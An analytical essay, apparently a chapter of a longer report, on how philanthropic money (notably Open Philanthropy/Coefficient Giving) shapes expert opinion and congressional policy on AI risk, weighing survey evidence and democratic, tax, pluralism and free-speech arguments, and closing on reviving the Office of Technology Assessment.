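Surveys of published AI researchers include many people outside this community. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an outcome that bad at least a 10% chance.

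Open Philanthropy helped pay for the survey of AI researchers, and only about 15% of those invited took part. People worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. If everyone who didn't respond would have put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction below 10%, the share putting it at 10% or more would fall from 38% to about 6%. That would still be roughly a thousand published researchers, most of whom presumably work on other topics and have never had a grant from Open Philanthropy.

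In 2016, before most of the money arrived, several of the same researchers asked 352 AI researchers the same question, again with some support from Open Philanthropy, and the median answer was also 5%. If grants had swayed opinion across the field, one would expect the median to have risen by 2023. Support for safety research did rise. The share who wanted society to give it higher priority went from 49% in 2016 to about 70% in 2023. ChatGPT's release could explain that increase, as could the growth of the field that Open Philanthropy was funding.

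The Pew Research Center, which doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving, surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in 2024. More than half expected AI to benefit the country over the next twenty years, and a similar share worried more that government would regulate it too little than too much. Pew asked mainly about matters such as jobs and misinformation, so this says little about extinction. (Even Pew has a link to the field, since the Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder, also support METR.)

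AI company employees are paid by businesses that would mostly lose from a slowdown. According to The Stanford Review, 1,300 of them, from all the leading American AI companies, signed the July 2026 letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the decade above 10%. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. People who give up a well-paid job probably mean what they say, but they could still be wrong. When Wired asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet."

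These employees aren't a random sample either. Many effective altruists joined AI companies because they were already worried, and nobody has surveyed the colleagues who didn't sign. Palisade Research's interviews with current and former AI company staff have the same weakness. Palisade had also received $2.1 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*.

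Some company leaders warned about the dangers of AI before they had any of this money. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, before OpenAI existed and two years before Open Philanthropy's grant to it. Altman may still have had business reasons. Saying that a technology could end the world also suggests that it is powerful, and a company already in the lead may welcome rules that slow its competitors. In September 2026, when Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call to pace AI development, each may also have hoped that the others would slow down more.

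thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, argues against the marketing explanation that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing extinction, which would be odd if they wanted to advertise it. This is only moderately persuasive, because a company may want to advertise a danger and still leave the talking to its chief executive.

Ordinary Americans are worried too. In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. David Shor, a Democratic pollster, found that 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Neither Politico nor Shor depends on Coefficient Giving, but most respondents will have got their views from the news, where they may have heard the experts it pays, so their answers are better evidence about politics than about AI. AI is also a lower priority for the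 public than one might expect from these figures. Even after interest jumped in the week of Coxon's resignation, Shor's respondents ranked it 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

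## Democratic objections and the replies of funders

Americans who consider AI a middling concern might object when a few donors help make it Congress's top priority, even if the donors are right about the danger. This objection applies even if no one has bought, selected or frightened an expert.

Suppose night flights damage people's hearts, all of Halden's researchers are honest, and teams without Halden money have confirmed their results. A ban would prevent 200 heart attacks a year, but it would also close a cargo hub that employs 5,000 people. Cardiologists can count the heart attacks, but they have no more right than anyone else to decide how to weigh them against the jobs, because that isn't a medical question. If Halden's money determines whether Congress considers a ban at all, other citizens have lost some of their say, even though every fact in the bill is correct.

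### Three arguments for an equal say

Rob Reich, who earlier supplied an argument in favour of foundations, is also one of their best-known critics. Summarising his book *Just Giving* (2018) in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Citizens of a democracy should have an equal opportunity to influence politics.
2. A large foundation gives its donor far more influence than other citizens have.
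3. Voters can't remove the donor, and a foundation has no customers who could go elsewhere.
4. The law nevertheless gives foundations tax breaks and lets them last for ever.
5. A democracy should support such power only if it gets something in return that serves democratic ends.

Reich concludes that foundations need a justification, and that the donor's generosity isn't one. This leaves open whether they can provide it.

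The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* objects that it defines accountability too formally, and compares foundations with federal judges, who never face voters but still respond to informal pressure. Foundations do too. Ford's trustees, for example, closed the Behavioral Sciences Program partly because they feared Congress. But informal pressure only works if people know what a foundation is doing and are willing to complain. Reich reports that fewer than 10% of American foundations have a website, and the people who know a foundation best are often hoping for its money.

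Emma Saunders-Hastings, in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), is more concerned with how a gift changes the relationship between people:

1. Citizens should share control, as equals, over matters that affect them in common.
2. A donor who attaches conditions to a large gift can gain control over such a matter that other citizens lack.
3. Good intentions, good results and a willing recipient don't change this.

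A gift can therefore make people better off and still place the donor above them. In an interview for Examining Ethics' *Philanthropy and Democracy* (2022), she cites the Gates Foundation's help for states that wanted federal education money. The officials who took it weren't corrupt, and presumably wanted more money for their schools. But unlike someone who gives $50, the foundation could offer enough to give them a reason to adopt its priorities, much as a campaign contribution might.

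Saunders-Hastings also objects to paternalism, by which she means influencing people for their own good in the belief that one can judge that good better than they can. Halden would be paternalistic if its staff thought that people near airports could not judge for themselves whether they preferred quiet nights or jobs. The charge fits AI policy less well, because donors who fear extinction are trying to protect everybody, including themselves.

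Theodore Lechterman, another political theorist, asks how Saunders-Hastings would decide which matters citizens should control in common. He suggests that Americans may have accepted the donors' role, since they could have elected politicians who promised to replace it. In *Response to Theodore M. Lechterman's Review of Private Virtues, Public Vices*, she answers that a national election can't show this, because many people affected by philanthropy in schools and hospitals do complain about it. Her answer is weaker for policy fellows, because an elected senator chose to take the fellow and can send the fellow away. But the senator's consent counts for less if the office can't afford its own specialist.

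Lechterman's *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2021) bears most directly on policy expertise. He argues from the premises that citizens should make public decisions together and on equal terms, and that being rich shouldn't give anyone more political power (*The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, 2022). If some people are much richer than others and donations are unlimited, the rich will have the most influence over which groups exist to argue about policy. Voters may then choose in a fair election, but among options that wealthy people did the most to prepare.

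He concludes that governments should take responsibility for essentials such as basic education, and should limit how much wealth determines who can fund public debate. Unlike the hegemony thesis, his argument does not depend on a ruling class with a shared outlook, because donors could disagree about everything and still have more influence than other people.

A funder could reply that people never have equal influence. A good columnist or a union leader has more than most people, and few would call that undemocratic. But columnists lose influence when readers stop finding them convincing, and union members can vote their leader out, while Halden's heir keeps his influence for as long as he has the money.

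### What taxpayers add to a $100 million gift

Suppose the heir has an income of $500 million in 2026 and gives the Halden Foundation $100 million in cash. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026) describes the current federal rules.

1. He can deduct cash gifts to a private foundation up to 30% of his income. That is $150 million, so the whole gift fits under the limit.
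2. From 2026, gifts worth the first 0.5% of his income earn no deduction. This removes $2.5 million and leaves $97.5 million.
3. His top tax rate is 37%, but a new limit cuts the value of the deduction to 35 cents per dollar. He therefore saves $34.1 million.

The limit in the third step removes 2/37 of a top earner's deductions, as the Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026) explains. His $97.5 million in deductions shrinks to about $92.2 million, and 37% of that is $34.1 million.

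Giving shares would save him more. If he gives listed shares that he bought long ago for almost nothing, he can deduct their full market value, up to 20% of his income, which is $100 million here. He also avoids tax on the gain. NerdWallet's *Capital Gains Tax* gives the top rate on long-term gains as 20%, plus a 3.8% tax on investment income, so he would have owed $23.8 million if he had sold the shares.

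| | Cash | Shares that cost almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Halden receives | $100 million | $100 million |
| Income tax saved by the deduction | $34.1 million | $34.1 million |
| Tax on the gain avoided | none | $23.8 million |
| Total tax saved | $34.1 million | $57.9 million |
| What the heir gives up | $65.9 million | $42.1 million |

The second column assumes that he would otherwise have sold the shares. If he had kept them until he died, nobody would have paid income tax on the gain, but his estate could have owed 40% of their value.

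The government loses the income tax quickly, while Halden has to pay out only 5% of its assets a year. If its assets stay at about $100 million, its spending takes nearly seven years to match the tax lost on the cash gift. Halden also pays 1.39% tax on its investment income, where the heir might have paid 23.8%.

Reich writes that donors are "subsidized to exercise a liberty they already possess". Based on the cash figures, taxpayers, including some who work at the cargo hub, contributed about $2 million of the $6 million Halden gave to four universities.

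A think tank that opposes the ban can also receive deductible gifts, so the subsidy isn't reserved for Halden's opinions. But the law favours the opinions of people with high incomes, since they save more on each dollar they give. A single person in the 12% tax bracket who gives $1,000 saves at most $120, and before 2026 most such donors saved nothing. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the richest 0.1% of taxpayers will receive 39.4% of the benefit from charitable deductions in 2026.

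Reich would replace the deduction with a credit at the same rate for everyone, perhaps 25% of each gift, with the credit capped at $1,000 a year. Halden's heir would then get $1,000 from the government instead of $34.1 million. But the heir could still spend the other $65.9 million on research and fellows, as Reich acknowledges. The tax argument is a good reason to change the subsidy, but it has little bearing on what donors should be free to do with their own share.

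### Many funders or one

Funders can reply that foundations check one another and the government. Lechterman partly agrees, because majorities decide what governments pay for and people with unusual concerns need another way to pursue them. If only 5% of voters care about aircraft noise, no party may take it up, but a foundation can. The United States had about 200 private foundations in 1930 and nearly 100,000 in 2014, according to Reich, so for almost any foundation there is likely to be another that disagrees with it.

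However, foundations can only check one another if they decide separately. Suppose ten foundations work on aircraft noise, and each would reject an unusual proposal 60% of the time for reasons of its own. All ten would reject the same proposal only about 0.6% of the time. If nine of them follow the judgement of the tenth, or if the tenth has nearly all the money, the chance that the proposal goes unfunded is close to 60%.

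The education historian Diane Ravitch thought that American school philanthropy had lost its variety in this way. In *Funding Conventional Wisdom* (2013), she recalls that foundations tried many ways of improving schools until Ford, Carnegie, Rockefeller and a few other traditional funders receded at the start of the century. The total number of foundations grew throughout that period.

Open Philanthropy's method of choosing grants made such dominance more likely. In "Hits-based Giving", an essay Open Philanthropy published in 2016, its former leader Holden Karnofsky advised looking for neglected causes and hesitating to fund anything that would suit another funder. This is sensible for a donor who wants every dollar to make a difference, but a rich funder that follows the advice will often become the main funder of whatever it supports, as Open Philanthropy did with CSET and Horizon. The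 pluralist defence is therefore weakest in the fields where such a funder is most active.

Karnofsky also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because he thought compromises between many people seldom produce anything extraordinary. In 2016 every grant needed his approval and Cari Tuna's. He preferred a world in which individuals pursue the ideas that excite them and the better ideas gradually win support. That system would work well if many such individuals had similar amounts of money, but it works less well when two people can approve or refuse most of the grants in a field.

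The wider argument over AI regulation looks more pluralistic, since groups that Coefficient Giving supports face companies with much larger political budgets. That competition helps people like Deborah Raji less, because neither side prioritizes the present harms that worry her.

Philanthropy will gain new donors if Alexander Berger is right about how much AI wealth will flow into it. But many of them will have made their money at Anthropic or OpenAI, so their views may be less varied than one would expect from that many donors.

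### Ideas that need a patient funder

Reich's own justification for foundations, which he calls the discovery argument, treats their lack of accountability as an advantage. Governments don't know in advance which policies will work. Voters punish politicians for expensive failures, and companies need to make money fairly soon. A foundation faces neither pressure, so it can try something for twenty years and accept that it may fail.

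In Reich's account, a foundation's project "auditions" for public money, and an elected government then decides whether to take it over. Andrew Carnegie's philanthropy helped create more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917, on condition that towns also contributed, usually 10% a year. After the grants stopped, residents wanted the libraries enough to pay for them.

Karnofsky made a more ambitious version of this argument. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with another that had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He thought them equally good because the expected number of deaths prevented is 500 in both cases. He also thought that a few huge successes probably account for most of what philanthropy achieves, and that a funder looking for them should accept many failures. He cited Katharine McCormick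 as an example, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when governments and other funders were neglecting it.

This meant backing ideas that most people, including many experts, didn't accept. Karnofsky wrote that laying the groundwork for a change in expert opinion on an important topic would be a strong candidate for a "hit". Critics could read this as a plan to manufacture consensus, though a fairer reading is that he wanted to win an argument. He thought a funder should be willing to side with some experts against others, but that it would be a bad sign if no experts agreed with the funder. This is selective funding, but he described it openly, and it becomes misleading only if someone later cites the chosen experts as an independent sample.

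He was equally open about the risk of an echo chamber, and his essay contains much of the evidence for a charge of insularity against Open Philanthropy. He had friends in effective altruism, lived with some of them, and didn't want to stop taking their advice on grants. His safeguards included disclosing such ties to the people who approved grants and looking for the best counterarguments.

Open Philanthropy deserves some credit by Reich's standard. He cites several observers who find most foundations timid, but Open Philanthropy funded work on AI risk years before ChatGPT. If the danger proves as serious as it thought, that funding will be one of the best examples of discovery by any foundation.

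The discovery argument works best when people can refuse the result. Women could choose not to take the pill McCormick funded, and towns could turn down a Carnegie library. But Karnofsky's examples also include the donors who built up the conservative legal movement, whose ideas affect people through the courts whether or not they agree with them. Karnofsky said he chose his examples for the size of their effects, not for whether the effects were good.

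A failed policy can also do harm, unlike the failed grant in Karnofsky's arithmetic. Suppose the second $1 million grant pays for work on a new law, and there is still a 10% chance that the law prevents 5,000 deaths but also a 45% chance that it causes 600. The expected benefit falls from 500 lives saved to 230. Karnofsky advised funders to consider the worst plausible outcome of a grant. But the funder makes that estimate, and other people live with the consequences if it is wrong, as schools did with teacher evaluation.

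Policy fellows are the hardest case for the discovery argument. Reich leaves one stage to democracy, in which elected officials judge the results of a pilot, and a fellow who drafts a bill or suggests witnesses is helping them do it. If Halden pays for soundproofing in 500 bedrooms and measures people's blood pressure, a senator can look at the results and say no. If Halden also pays for the aide who explains the results to the senator, it has a part in both the pilot and the senator's decision.

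A fellowship programme could itself be the pilot if it was meant to show Congress that it needs technical staff and should start paying for them. Remco Zwetsloot's hope that programmes like Horizon will become unnecessary fits this idea. But half a century after the first AAAS fellows arrived, privately funded programmes still supply much of Congress's technical help. Congress may now have less reason to hire its own technical staff because it can get fellows for free.

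### A counterweight to companies

Even when foundations stay out of politics, Congress hears more from some citizens than others. Companies have lobbyists, but most people who might suffer from a new technology don't, and foundations can pay for someone to argue their side. Saunders-Hastings takes this argument seriously. Economic interests have often captured public institutions, so she thinks it is risky to assume that removing philanthropy would return control to voters. In reply, Lechterman accepts that private donors may sometimes serve democratic ideals better than governments do, but wants donors to give the people affected a say and to treat their own role as temporary.

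Whether a counterweight helps depends on what voters want. Suppose a rule on AI can be anywhere from 0 (no regulation) to 100 (very strict). Companies acting alone would get a rule of 10, and foundations pushing the other way would raise it to 60. If the average voter wants 50, the foundations narrow the gap between the rule and public opinion from 40 points to 10. If the average voter wants 30, they widen it from 20 points to 30.

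Polls suggest that many voters share the donors' concern about AI, which makes the counterweight defence fairly strong. But donors still choose which concerns to support. A voter worried about losing a job to AI may find that the best-funded experts on the public's side are working on pandemics and rogue systems.

The defence also depends on funders being independent of the companies they are meant to counterbalance. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation is a more convincing counterweight to Meta and Google than to Anthropic, because it owns shares in Anthropic.

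### Free speech and free association

Funders also have a right to argue for what they believe. Anyone may publish a pamphlet about aircraft noise, join with others who agree, and pay a researcher to help. Lechterman adds that independent groups need money from outside the government, which could otherwise silence them by withdrawing its funding. He thinks this matters most when a government is gathering power and threatening basic liberties.

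In 2026, the administration that would administer any new limits on foundations includes officials who have called effective altruism "dangerous." If a rule let officials decide which foundations were distorting public debate, they could use it against their critics. Limits that apply to every foundation above a certain size, whatever its opinions, would be much safer.

But the right to free speech doesn't include a right to a subsidy or a right to supply staff to a Senate office. If Congress abolished the charitable deduction, Halden's heir could still publish whatever he liked. The Senate decides who works in its offices and on what terms, and it could refuse all fellows with outside salaries without silencing anyone. So the free-speech defence is strong for research and think tanks but gives little protection to fellowships.

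### More donors or public expertise

Some reforms would keep private money but spread the power that comes with it. Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors* suggests requiring foundations to raise a little of their money from the public, as public charities must, and to have more varied boards. Saunders-Hastings would allow tax deductions only for gifts without conditions. This would weaken the bargaining power she objects to, but donors could still choose the recipient. Halden, for example, could give an unrestricted $2 million to a group that already wants a ban.

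Lechterman's proposal is more radical. Every citizen would get a voucher to give to a non-profit, and groups that take part in public debate could accept only vouchers for that work. Rich people could buy more vouchers, but the price would rise with each one. Suppose a voucher is worth $100 to the group that receives it, and the first extra one costs a donor $100, the second $101, the third $102, and so on. Giving a think tank $100,000 would then cost a donor about $600,000, and giving it $1 million would cost about $51 million. At those prices, the $55 million that launched CSET would have cost about $151 billion.

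A gentler price scale would allow more large gifts, but any scale steep enough to equalise influence would also make big, unpopular bets very expensive, and the discovery argument depends on someone being able to make those bets. If a think tank counts as part of public debate, Lechterman's voucher scheme and Reich's case for patient foundations can't both fully apply to it.

Having more donors doesn't resolve Saunders-Hastings's objection either. Some middle-class donors form giving circles, in which they pool their money and decide together where it goes. She calls these circles "not democratic bodies but highly deliberative aristocratic ones", because the people affected by the gifts still have no vote. Replacing one furniture heir with a thousand would let the heirs check one another, but it would give the workers at the cargo hub no more say.

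Publicly funded expertise does better on this point, because voters can remove the people who control it. Congress had such a body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), overseen by a board of six senators and six representatives split evenly between the parties. Foundation for American Innovation's *Office of Technology Assessment* reports that OTA had around 200 staff in 1995, when Congress voted to close it. The Republicans who had just won control of Congress had promised to cut legislative staff. They also thought the Congressional Research Service could take over many of OTA's duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*.

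The replacements for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) were slow to grow. The OTA issued roughly 34 publications a year. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts 16 technology assessments by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. The OTA's total includes shorter papers, so the comparison slightly overstates the difference. The GAO created a dedicated team only in 2019, when it planned to expand the team from 49 analysts to 140.

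Members of Congress have tried to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million to re-establish it (Behrens 2019, *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*). Six years later, 34 representatives requested the same sum in a letter (Center for Study of Responsive Law, *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need for Office of Technology Assessment*). That sum is small by the standards of AI philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's commitments in August 2026 alone would have funded the OTA for nearly eight years at its 1995 budget, adjusted for inflation.

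Another approach is to strengthen the expertise Congress already has. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, published two draft bills that still needed sponsors. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would write the GAO's technology team into law. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a science and technology adviser for Congress. The House Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore would choose this adviser together, for a renewable term of five years.

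Foundations would still have some influence over Congress if it relied on public experts, because those experts would read much of the same research. If most studies of aircraft noise come from Halden's grantees, a government analyst who summarises the literature fairly will pass on Halden's choices about what to fund. A permanent office can, however, look for the missing studies and ask people whom Halden turned down. Kevin Kosar told Transformer that legislators need a broker who can help them understand "what they're not being told". A fellow who leaves after a year and may want another job in the same field is less able to do that.

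Public money also puts pressure on experts. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved Republican proposals to cut the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) budget by 49%, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *OTA*. A GAO analyst has reason to worry about annoying the majority party, just as a think tank worries about annoying its largest donor. This is a good argument for also keeping some privately funded experts, especially ones the government dislikes.

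Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment but never repealed the law that created it, so the office could reopen if an annual spending bill included money for it. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 could provide that money.
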